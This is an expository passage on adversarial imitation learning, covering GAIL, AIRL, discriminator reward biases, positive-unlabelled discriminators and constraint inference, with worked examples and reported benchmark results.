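If the list of features leaves out something that matters, matching the averages guarantees little. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore matched how often the learner takes every action in every state. They describe a policy π by its occupancy measure,

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), summed over all time steps t,

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The forward pass over the small town computed the same quantity without the discount, giving 0.7 for the ring road, 0.2 for the high street and 0.1 for the lanes.

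A policy's expected reward is Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), where ρ is its occupancy measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward under every reward function of states and actions. The occupancy measure also determines the policy. For example, 0.2 of the 0.3 visits to the market square continue along the high street, so the policy chooses the high street there with probability 2/3.

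Ho and Ermon then showed that maximum causal entropy IRL, with an unrestricted reward and no regularisation, is the dual of maximising the policy's causal entropy subject to the learner's occupancy measure equalling the demonstrator's. The reward r(s, a) is the multiplier for the constraint on that state and action. This is Ziebart and colleagues' derivation with one constraint per state-action pair instead of one per feature. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning yields a policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure, so someone who wants only the policy might as well match occupancy measures directly.

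Matching the demonstrations exactly is a poor aim when there are few of them. In a large environment, a few demonstrations leave nearly every state-action pair unvisited, and the learner would have to avoid all of those pairs merely for lack of data. The same problem arose with route C, where maximising the likelihood pushed the reward down without limit. Ho and Ermon replaced the strict constraint with a penalty that grows smoothly with the mismatch, which they computed using a classifier.

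Let p(s, a) and q(s, a) be the demonstrator's and the learner's occupancy measures, scaled to add up to one, and let D(s, a) be the discriminator's probability that a state and action come from a demonstration. The objective of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is

min over π, max over D: Σ p log D + Σ q log(1 − D) − λH(π),

where H is the causal entropy and λ sets its weight. For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is D = p/(p + q). Putting this into the first two terms gives

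KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) − 2 log 2, with m = (p + q)/2.

The two KL divergences sum to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The best discriminator's score therefore measures how badly the learner matches the demonstrator. The sum is 0 for a perfect match and 2 log 2, about 1.39, when the two distributions don't overlap.

In the three-route example, the demonstrations are 80% A and 20% B. Twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner and the demonstrator is 0.35 nats if the learner spreads its trips evenly, and 0.007 nats if it takes C on 1% of its trips and otherwise copies the demonstrator. The penalty for undemonstrated behaviour is therefore finite, whereas the KL divergence of q from p would be infinite if the learner ever took C.

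Each pass of GAIL's training loop runs the current policy to collect trajectories, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes a reinforcement learning step on the policy with −log(1 − D) as the reward. A limit on the size of the policy step keeps noisy estimates from moving the policy too far. The reward changes with each discriminator update.

### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the known reward, and each trajectory contained about 50 state-action pairs. For seven of the tasks, the table gives the average scores with the smallest number of demonstrations. "Feature matching" is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method for neural network policies.

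| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11 | – | −67 | −4 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

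Behavioural cloning caught up on some tasks when it had more data. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,384 on the hopper and 3,719 on the half-cheetah, but only 1,599 on the walker, where GAIL scored 6,832. On the reacher, an arm that moves to a target, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL with 4 or 18 demonstrations and roughly matched it with 11. Feature matching, which compares only a short list of averages, did about as well as GAIL on the hopper, but on the ant it scored far below the −70 of a policy that acts at random.

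GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps in the simulator. The learner took 25 million steps on the half-cheetah, hopper, walker and ant, and 75 million on the humanoid. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to the number the demonstrators needed to learn from the true reward.

### Why the learner has to act

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains the advantage over behavioural cloning by treating imitation as a game between a learner and a discriminator. A moment here is the average total of a function f over a policy's trajectories. The discriminator picks the f whose moment differs most between demonstrator and learner, and the learner changes its policy to shrink that difference. If the true reward is among the functions allowed, the learner's average total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the largest difference. If the learner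 can represent the demonstrator's policy, the largest difference is zero when the game ends.

If the discriminator may use a function f, it may also use −f. It can therefore penalise what the learner does too often and reward what it does too seldom, as with the lanes, and the game doesn't mark either side as bad.

Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, and a single wrong step at the start sends the learner over a cliff permanently. The demonstrator never takes that step, but the learner takes it 10% of the time and otherwise acts perfectly. Behavioural cloning compares actions only in the states that the demonstrator visited. In those states, the learner's error averages 0.1% over the 100 steps, yet it loses about ten steps' worth of reward per attempt. Comparing whole trajectories makes the mistake easy to detect, because the learner spends about a tenth of all its steps at the bottom of the cliff.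 In general, Swamy and colleagues prove that with an average error of ε per step over T steps, behavioural cloning can lose reward proportional to εT², while a method that matches reward moments can lose only an amount proportional to εT. On this account, the learner's samples are needed because they show where its mistakes lead.

The better bound comes with a harder search. If each of 20 steps offers two actions and the paths never rejoin, the learner must search more than a million trajectories, while behavioural cloning makes 20 separate choices between two actions.

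AdRIL, one of Swamy and colleagues' algorithms, comes closest to labelling behaviour as good or bad. In a simplified case, its reward is 1 at each demonstrated state and action, slightly negative at those in earlier attempts that don't match a demonstration, and 0 elsewhere. But these rewards are the difference between two averages, and AdRIL recalculates them as the learner changes. An older method, SQIL, also rewards demonstrated steps over the learner's own, but never updates the rewards. In the tests, SQIL's performance collapsed on some tasks, while AdRIL's did not and was better than GAIL's on all of them. This favours the matching view, since the "labels" worked reliably only when they were updated to reflect the remaining mismatch.

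### What remains at convergence

The first difference between the likelihood view and the matching view is what should remain when training ends. Under the likelihood view, a reward function should remain. In GAIL, which takes the matching view, the best discriminator at that point outputs one half for everything that both the expert and the learner do, so the reward is flat there.

The reason is the order in which the two sides of the game move. In MaxEnt IRL, the reward changes a little at a time, and the learner finds its best policy after each change. The reward is therefore a running total of past differences between the expert's behaviour and the learner's. On the three routes, these differences add up until A's reward is 1.39 above B's, and that gap remains after the differences vanish. In GAIL, the policy changes a little at a time and the discriminator adapts to the current policy,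 so it measures only the present difference. When the learner takes A on 80% of its trips and B on 20%, no difference is left to measure. By then neither the learner nor the expert takes C, so the discriminator's output for C can be anything.

The entropy bonus changes this slightly. A learner with an entropy bonus of weight λ takes each route with probability proportional to exp(R/λ), where R is the route's reward. At the end of training, the rewards of A and B must therefore differ by λ times the log of the ratio of their probabilities, which is about 0.0014 when λ = 0.001. The discriminator's reward then has the same shape as the MaxEnt reward but is a thousandth of the size, and with λ = 0 it is flat. Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on any task except the reacher.

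This also clarifies the claim that the reward is only a multiplier. A multiplier measures how strongly a constraint must act against the objective. In MaxEnt IRL the objective favours randomness, and the rewards measure the force needed at each point to move the policy away from it. Without that preference for randomness, a learner that already matches the demonstrator needs no force to keep matching.

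### Flat but not neutral

A constant reward can still influence behaviour when episodes vary in length. With D at one half everywhere, GAIL's formula −log(1 − D) gives a reward of 0.69 at every step, while another common formula, log D, gives −0.69. Simulators usually give no reward after an episode ends, so a learner gets more total reward from long episodes under the first formula and from short ones under the second.

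Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that this can outweigh what the discriminator has learned. Their example has three states, which could be the station, the market square and the hospital. The demonstrator drives from the station to the square and on to the hospital. The learner does the same but first returns from the square to the station once. The best discriminator gives these results:

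| Leg | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| Station to square | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Square back to station | 0 | 0 |
| Square to hospital | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's trip earns 1.78 and the trip with the loop earns 2.44. The discriminator gives the return leg zero probability of having been demonstrated, but the formula cannot go below zero, so it cannot penalise that leg. The learner then collects the reward for the first leg twice.

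Kostrikov and colleagues also ran the hopper, a one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator whose output was fixed at one half. Without any demonstrations, the learner scored around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behavioural cloning. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward per step teaches it to stay upright. GAIL had the same advantage on the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, so its scores there may be partly due to the reward formula. Half-cheetah episodes have a fixed length, so GAIL's success on that task with four demonstrations is stronger evidence that it learned from them.

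The same formula did harm on tasks where speed matters. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, and GAIL's formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. Using log D instead would only reverse the bias. The difference log D − log(1 − D) can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps, so most of them earn a negative reward and the learner may end the episode to avoid more of it.

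Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the end of an episode as a state that the learner never leaves. The discriminator classifies this state like any other, so finishing earns a learned reward instead of an automatic zero. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

### Keeping a reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to keep both GAIL's efficiency and a reward. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies Finn and colleagues' density-based discriminator to single steps:

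D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a learned function and π is the learner's policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), the learned function plus an entropy bonus. At convergence, D is still one half for every state and action the learner visits, but exp(f) now equals π(a | s), which by then is the demonstrator's policy. So f is the log of the demonstrator's action probabilities.

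This f equals the advantage, the value of an action compared with the value of the state. The advantage depends on where actions lead, so f can't yet be used as a reward elsewhere. Suppose the drivers leaving the station turn right onto the ring road 70% of the time and left to the market square 30% of the time. Then f is log 0.7 for a right turn and log 0.3 for a left turn. If the town rebuilds the junction and swaps where the two turns lead, a policy trained on f will still turn right 70% of the time, so it will take the ring road on only 30% of its trips. A reward attached to the roads themselves would keep the ring road's share at 70%.

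The cause is the free number per state that, as Cao and colleagues showed, even perfect knowledge of a policy leaves open. If Φ(s) is that number, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of a step from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, because over a whole trajectory the additions cancel except at its two ends. Such a change is called reward shaping. AIRL gives the shaping a place of its own:

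f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is meant to be the reward, and h absorbs the shaping. In the town, f for the turn onto the ring road is the road's reward (1.95) minus the log of the partition function at the station (2.30), which gives −0.36. If h is 2.30 at the station, g can still be 1.95.

Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals the value of each state, both up to a constant, if three conditions hold. The environment must be deterministic, the true reward must depend only on the state, and every pair of states must be linked by a chain in which any two neighbours can both be reached in one step from some common state. They also prove a converse, that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The constant is harmless if episodes never end, but if they can end early, it acts as a bonus or penalty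 for every step, which is the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found.

In small random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered the advantage, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics did barely better than chance. Two larger tests changed the environment after the reward was learned. In a maze, Fu and colleagues moved the wall to block the demonstrated path, and only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal. In the other test, they shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged "ant". The results were as follows.

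| What was carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Reward from the whole-trajectory discriminator, state-only | −43.4 |
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl forward on its hind legs, a gait that nobody had demonstrated. GAIL's policy, which had been close to optimal for the intact ant, didn't move forward at all. Still, the ant scored well under half as much with AIRL's reward as with the true one, so AIRL hadn't fully recovered the true reward.

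When training and test conditions were the same, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well. AIRL scored 1,239 on the ant and 1,840 on the half-cheetah, while GAIL scored 1,359 and 1,643. Restricting AIRL's learned reward to states, which makes transfer possible, cut its half-cheetah score to 892, probably because the true reward there also depends on the actions.

### The likelihood view's reply

A defender of the likelihood view can accept that the reward is a multiplier. The weights that enforce the match are also the maximum likelihood estimates, as Gleave and Toyer show for maximum causal entropy IRL, and calling them multipliers doesn't make them worse estimates. Unlike a match, they can also predict behaviour where there is nothing to match. If the ring road closes, no learner can reproduce a record in which 70% of the trips use it, but the rewards of the other two roads still determine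 the predicted split of traffic between them.

Economists estimate preferences for this reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past data can't show what a lower one would do. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how owners would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions.

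However, the reply depends on the quality of the recovered reward, and later work has narrowed the conditions under which AIRL's reward transfers. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes environments where AIRL can't extract a transferable reward even though they meet Fu and colleagues' condition on linked states. It replaces that condition with one on the rank of the transition probability matrix, as does *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that AIRL does not identify rewards that depend on both state and action.

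A more promising way to get a transferable reward is to collect demonstrations under more than one set of dynamics. If the drivers turn right 70% of the time before the junction is rebuilt and left 70% of the time afterwards, no fixed reward for turning right fits both records, but a reward for using the ring road does. Earlier theory showed that two demonstrators with the same reward and sufficiently different dynamics are enough if we know their policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that this condition does not guarantee transfer when we have only finitely many demonstrations, and gives an algorithm with guarantees for that case.

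Demonstrations under many dynamics are hard to collect, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which dynamics to collect them under. The method first cycles through the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then chooses dynamics for further demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward. Its guarantee covers any new dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics were available for training.

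## The objection that the learner's samples are unlabelled

GAIL trains its discriminator to give demonstrations high scores and the learner's behaviour low ones. Early in training, this separates good behaviour from bad, because the learner fails at almost everything. Later, some of its attempts succeed, but training still pushes their scores down. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, object that this wrongly treats all the learner's attempts as failures. People who train a robot by imitation usually want it to complete the task, so the demonstrations are examples of success, and the learner's attempts are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures.

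The practical worry is that once the learner's successes resemble the demonstrations in everything that matters for the task, the discriminator can only separate the two by irrelevant features, such as the lighting or the position of a background object. A reward based on those features gives the learner no guidance.

The label "noise" is still correct as a record of where a trajectory came from. But GAIL also uses the classifier's output as a reward, and a classifier can identify a trajectory's source without measuring whether the trajectory succeeded.

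### Computing the loss on failures without labelled failures

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from positive examples and a mixture of unknown labels. Suppose that a share η of the learner's attempts are successes, and that these have the same distribution p as the demonstrations. If the failures have distribution n, the learner's distribution is

q = η p + (1 − η) n.

The share η is called the class prior. Let R⁺ be the average of −log D over a set of examples, which is their loss if they are successes, and R⁻ the average of −log(1 − D), which is their loss if they are failures. A classifier that separates successes from failures should minimise

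R = η R⁺(p) + (1 − η) R⁻(n).

Nobody has picked out the failures, so we can't compute R⁻(n) directly. But (1 − η) n equals q − η p, and therefore

(1 − η) R⁻(n) = R⁻(q) − η R⁻(p).

Both terms on the right are averages over data we have. The whole loss becomes

R = η R⁺(p) + R⁻(q) − η R⁻(p).

The term R⁻(q) penalises high scores for anything the learner does, including its successes. The last term subtracts the successes' share of this penalty, which it estimates from the demonstrations. Suppose 40% of the attempts succeed, and the classifier gives every success a score of 0.8 and every failure 0.1. Then R⁻(q) is 0.707, of which the successes contribute 0.644. Subtracting their contribution leaves 0.063, which comes from the failures alone.

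The cancellation fails if the classifier memorises the demonstrations. Suppose it scores them at 0.999 and everything the learner does at 0.1. The estimated loss on failures is now 0.11 − 0.4 × 6.91, or about −2.7, although a real loss can't be negative. Training can keep lowering this estimate without teaching the classifier anything about failure. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), using 100 labelled even handwritten digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. A neural network trained on the uncorrected loss ended with a higher test loss than one trained on 100 labelled even and 50 labelled odd digits.

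Their correction puts a floor under the estimate. In the form that Xu and Denil use for imitation, the loss is

η R⁺(p) + max(−β, R⁻(q) − η R⁻(p)),

where β is a small tolerance, since an estimate from one small batch may dip below zero by chance. If a batch falls below the floor, Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. On the digits, the corrected loss gave the best test result of the three. (When Xu and Denil write the formula out in logarithms, they appear to swap the demonstrations and the learner's samples in the second term. The general form above follows from the derivation.)

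### Walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested this on three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker, a robot arm lifting a toy banana, and the same arm stacking a red cube on a blue one. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received exact positions, so that any difference in results would come from the reward. They used 50 demonstrations for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking, all from a policy trained on the true reward. Each result is an average of five trials.

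On the walker, every method came close to the demonstrator. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing. GAIL with heavy image augmentation (random crops, flips, noise and colour changes) did learn, but the non-negative PU version learned faster and ended close to the demonstrator. On stacking, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version performed much better than augmented GAIL but did not reach the best possible performance.

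The most informative test used demonstrations that the discriminators had not been trained on. On the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting its training demonstrations but rejected more of the new ones as training went on, because it had learned to recognise particular recordings. The PU discriminator accepted both sets throughout, and both discriminators correctly rejected a separate set of failures.

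As training went on, the PU discriminator also classified more of the learner's attempts as successes, until the share roughly matched the chosen prior. This is weaker evidence, because the loss itself encourages about that share. The loss doesn't determine which attempts are classified as successes, and Xu and Denil acknowledge that this depends on the classifier's built-in tendencies.

The prior, which is the assumed share of successes among the learner's samples, had to be chosen by trial. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. With lower values the discriminator classified everything as a failure, and with higher values it classified everything as a success. The true share rises as the learner improves, but the prior stays fixed throughout training, which the paper describes as not strictly correct.

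Xu and Denil applied the same loss to a reward model trained on scored examples instead of demonstrations. Such a model can be badly wrong about states unlike its examples, and a policy will exploit the errors. In the lifting task, one policy dropped the banana and still earned a high reward because the gripper was out of the camera's view. To prevent this, they trained a PU discriminator with the scored states as positives and the learner's experience as unlabelled data, and set the reward to zero wherever the discriminator's output was 0.5 or less. On stacking, this version reached the best possible performance, while one that treated all the learner's experience as negative improved at first and then deteriorated.

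### What the wrong label does to an ideal discriminator

A false label need not do much damage, because it can weaken the signal without reversing it. Suppose all demonstrations are identical successes, and the learner reproduces that success at rate s and fails otherwise. With equal numbers of demonstrations and attempts, the best GAIL discriminator gives a success the score 1/(1 + s) and a failure the score 0. When half the attempts succeed, a success scores 0.67, which is still well above the score for a failure.

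The table compares this with an ideal non-negative PU discriminator whose prior stays at 0.5 and whose tolerance β is zero. The reward is GAIL's −log(1 − D), which is zero for a failure.

| Learner's success rate | GAIL's score for a success | GAIL's reward for a success | PU score for a success | PU score for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 1 | undetermined |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 |
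| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | – |

The PU discriminator gives the ideal answer only when the prior is right. If the prior is too high, the loss can reach its minimum without giving failures a low score, which fits the finding that high priors made everything look like a success. If the prior is too low, the score of a success is η/s. With a fixed prior of 0.5, this equals GAIL's score when every attempt succeeds, so the PU discriminator offers no advantage when false labels are most numerous. In practice, the discriminator's samples come from a store of past attempts that includes many early failures, so the success rate in the data lags behind the learner's current one.

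The likelihood gradient supports the same reply. If successes have total probability s under the current model, the gradient with respect to the reward for success is 1 − s, which stays positive until the model succeeds every time.

But the calculation assumes that a learner's success looks exactly like a demonstration. If some irrelevant detail appears in every demonstration and never in the learner's attempts, the best discriminator gives every attempt a score of 0, and the learner gains nothing by succeeding. A small set of demonstrations nearly always contains such details by accident, and a flexible classifier working from images can find them. The false labels therefore cause this harm only in combination with few demonstrations, irrelevant details and a flexible classifier.

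### Cues that identify the demonstrations

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this in a simulated robot trained to lift a red block from 100 human demonstrations. GAIL could learn the basic task if training stopped each attempt once the learner seemed to be succeeding, which kept most successful frames out of the negative data. This version failed when two other blocks were on the table. Its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, and it classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's attempts.

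The researchers then started the learner's training attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations. The labels were as false as before, but the positions no longer revealed which recordings were demonstrations, and performance improved greatly. This is good evidence that the difference in block positions had caused most of the earlier poor performance.

Limiting the discriminator's flexibility can't remove such a cue, because the discriminator needs the blocks' positions to detect whether the red one is in the air. Żołna and colleagues' method, TRAIL, instead uses the first ten frames of each recording. Nothing has happened yet in these frames, so any difference between the demonstrator's and the learner's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, so that it stops relying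 on the difference.

With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, while GAIL with shortened attempts scored about 30. Both methods also needed image augmentation, and without it their scores fell to about 10 and 5. TRAIL requires someone to know which parts of the data are irrelevant, but not to list every misleading feature. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, a 2023 paper, pursues a related remedy for misleading cues that arise when a dataset pools demonstrations from several sources.

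### Removing the successes

Deleting the false labels tests the objection more directly. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) did this in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". They used the true reward to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples, but never gave that reward to the learner. The table shows success rates in per cent for two tasks. The full sets contain 125,000 demonstrations for going to an object and 250,000 for putting one object next to another.

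| Task and method | 1/64 of the demonstrations | 1/8 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object: GAIL | 52.3 | 86.6 | 98.7 |
| Go to an object: successes removed | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Go to an object: false instructions | 98.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Put objects together: GAIL | 26.9 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
| Put objects together: successes removed | 66.7 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| Put objects together: false instructions | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

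Removing the successes raised the success rate on the first task by 47 points with about 2,000 demonstrations, but by only one point with all 125,000. The calculation above predicts this pattern, since false labels do little harm when the demonstrations are too many and too varied to memorise. The harm can be very large when demonstrations are few, which is the situation imitation learning is meant for. On the small set, GAIL did worse than behavioural cloning, which reached 67.3%.

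However, the filter both corrects labels and gives the discriminator information about the true reward that GAIL doesn't have, namely which attempts failed. (Wu and colleagues' sorting of a language model's solutions had the same two effects.) The "false instructions" method avoids using that information by pairing each of the learner's attempts with a randomly chosen different instruction. An attempt that reached the yellow key almost certainly fails as an attempt to reach the red ball, so it can serve as a negative example without anyone checking the result. A second discriminator learns to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. The method needs a task with many goals, but it solved or nearly solved both tasks at every size.

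Żołna and colleagues also tried building the negatives from demonstrations with false instructions, so that the discriminator never saw the learner's behaviour. Without the second discriminator, this version succeeded only 53.1% of the time at putting objects together, even with all the demonstrations, while ordinary GAIL reached 94.9%. They attribute this to the learner exploiting errors in the reward. The change eliminated false negatives, but it also removed the samples that would have exposed those errors.

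### PU learning as one restraint among several

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator, by training more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. The best regulariser overall was spectral normalisation, which limits how fast the discriminator's output can change as its input changes. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, performed almost as well. The PU loss usually performed worse, partly because it needed a very low learning rate for the discriminator. With this loss, a prior of 0.7 worked well on most tasks.

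Agents did excellently on the four easiest tasks without any restraint. If false labels were harmful in themselves, performance should have suffered most on these tasks, because successful learners produce the most false negatives. The discriminators in this study took joint angles and positions as input instead of images, so they had fewer irrelevant cues to find.

The PU loss beat the other restraints on the two tasks with human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. People pause, vary their speed and stop when they judge the job done. Orsini and colleagues suggest that discriminators overfit to these habits more easily than to the behaviour of a trained policy. Two tasks are too few to establish this, but the result is encouraging because real demonstrations usually come from people.

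### Fixed recordings and flawed demonstrations

The case for PU learning is stronger when the unlabelled data come from a fixed archive instead of the learner's current behaviour. The share of successes then stays constant, and there is no game in which the learner's successes balance the demonstrations. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained rewards on archives of 8,000 robot episodes per task, about a quarter of which were successful. They used a small part of the successes as demonstrations and left the rest unlabelled.

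| How the reward was learned | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Classifier with general restraints only | 173 | 232 |
| Classifier with TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| Classifier with PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The first row shows what a completely overfitted discriminator would produce. PU learning improved on the general restraints in both tasks, while TRAIL helped in one and hurt in the other.

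Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023), in *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples*, use PU learning as a first pass over such an archive. A PU classifier scores every trajectory, and those with the lowest average scores become "safe" negatives for a second classifier. They set the prior, the assumed share of expert steps, to 0.2. In one of their standard archives, the true share was about 0.17 (200,000 of 1.2 million steps). The prior can be set roughly right for a fixed archive, but this is much harder for a learner that keeps improving.

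All of these methods assume that the demonstrations are good. If some are poor, the demonstrations are the unsorted mixture of good and bad behaviour. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) introduces UID, which reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as unlabelled and the learner's current behaviour as the known class. Early in training, the learner resembles the worst demonstrations, so the discriminator gives those lower scores and the learner imitates the better ones.

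UID improved on GAIL in all three simulated walking and running tasks that Wang and colleagues tried. A positive-unlabelled (PU) version of GAIL that treated the learner's samples as the unlabelled mixture did about as well as plain GAIL or sometimes worse, because it still counted every demonstration as a success. UID doesn't completely remove the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that at the ideal end point the learner matches the whole mix of demonstrations, including the poor ones, so the benefit comes from the order in which it learns them.

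The formula also works with known failures instead of known successes. *SafeMIL* (2025) includes a comparison method that swaps the two classes in the PU loss to learn from trajectories marked as undesirable and others that are unlabelled.

### Recent methods

Not all recent work treats the learner's samples as unlabelled. *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) defends the older practice of using them as negative data, on the grounds that a learner performs worse than the demonstrator for the overwhelming majority of its training. The method trains one network to match the outputs of a frozen random network on demonstrations and to differ from them on the learner's behaviour. The reward is exp(−h), where h is the mismatch between the two networks' outputs.

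They also limit how steeply h can change. If a learner's state is within 0.1 of a demonstrated one, h can differ by at most 0.1, so the two rewards can differ by at most about 10%. A success that closely resembles a demonstration therefore keeps a similar reward even though it counts as a negative example. The method worked on difficult tasks, including a simulated humanoid, with as few as 20 recorded steps.

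*TAD* (2026), which trains a small robot policy to copy a larger one, also keeps the negative label but softens it. The discriminator's targets are 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the student instead of 1 and 0. This keeps the reward between about −2.2 and 2.2, so no single step can earn an extreme penalty. However, if the discriminator could identify the student perfectly from an irrelevant cue, the student's successes and failures would still get the same reward. The paper describes the reward as a measure of resemblance to the teacher, not of task success.

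*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead restricts the discriminator to eight features of a language model's responses, including scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, topic proportions and length. This prevents the discriminator from memorising wording, but also from rewarding any quality that the features don't capture.

The PU idea has spread to language models. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), a large model's single answer to each prompt is the only positive example. The small model's answers are unlabelled, and it ranks them by comparing them with the large model's answer, so a good one can rank highly. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative loss to data where one class is rare and some positives are hard to distinguish from negatives. A learner's early attempts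 have both properties, since few of them succeed and some of those barely do.

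## What absence from the demonstrations shows

A PU classifier allows for good behaviour among the learner's samples, but it can't show why some behaviour is missing from the demonstrations. If no recorded trip crosses a certain bridge, the driver may dislike the bridge, a rule may forbid it, his van may be too tall for it, or he may never have had a reason to go that way. MaxEnt IRL lowers the bridge's reward in all four cases, as long as the model predicted more crossings than the record contains. We can therefore use the contrast between predicted and recorded crossings to infer what to avoid only if the prediction was good, and otherwise the contrast just adds an assumption.

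### Inferring a prohibition

The prediction is most reliable when we know the reward and are missing only some of the rules. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a general-purpose model of cars that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h. If a particular road has a limit of 100 km/h, demonstrations from that road will contain no faster driving. The paper's method searches for the states, actions or features whose prohibition best explains what is missing from the demonstrations.

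Forbidding a set of trajectories removes them from the partition function. If the unconstrained model gives them a total probability of m, Z shrinks to (1 − m)Z, and every remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. If none of N demonstrations breaks the rule, their likelihood rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − m)ᴺ.

If one demonstration violates the constraint, the likelihood falls to zero. This is the size principle applied to the probabilities of routes instead of their number.

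Avoiding a route is stronger evidence of a prohibition when the model gives that route a higher probability. Suppose the model gives 20% of its probability to routes over the bridge, and ten trips all avoid them. The likelihood ratio in favour of a prohibition is 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3. If the model gives those routes only 1%, the ratio is about 1.1, and the ten trips provide almost no evidence of one. Reaching a ratio of 1,000 takes 31 trips in the first case and nearly 690 in the second.

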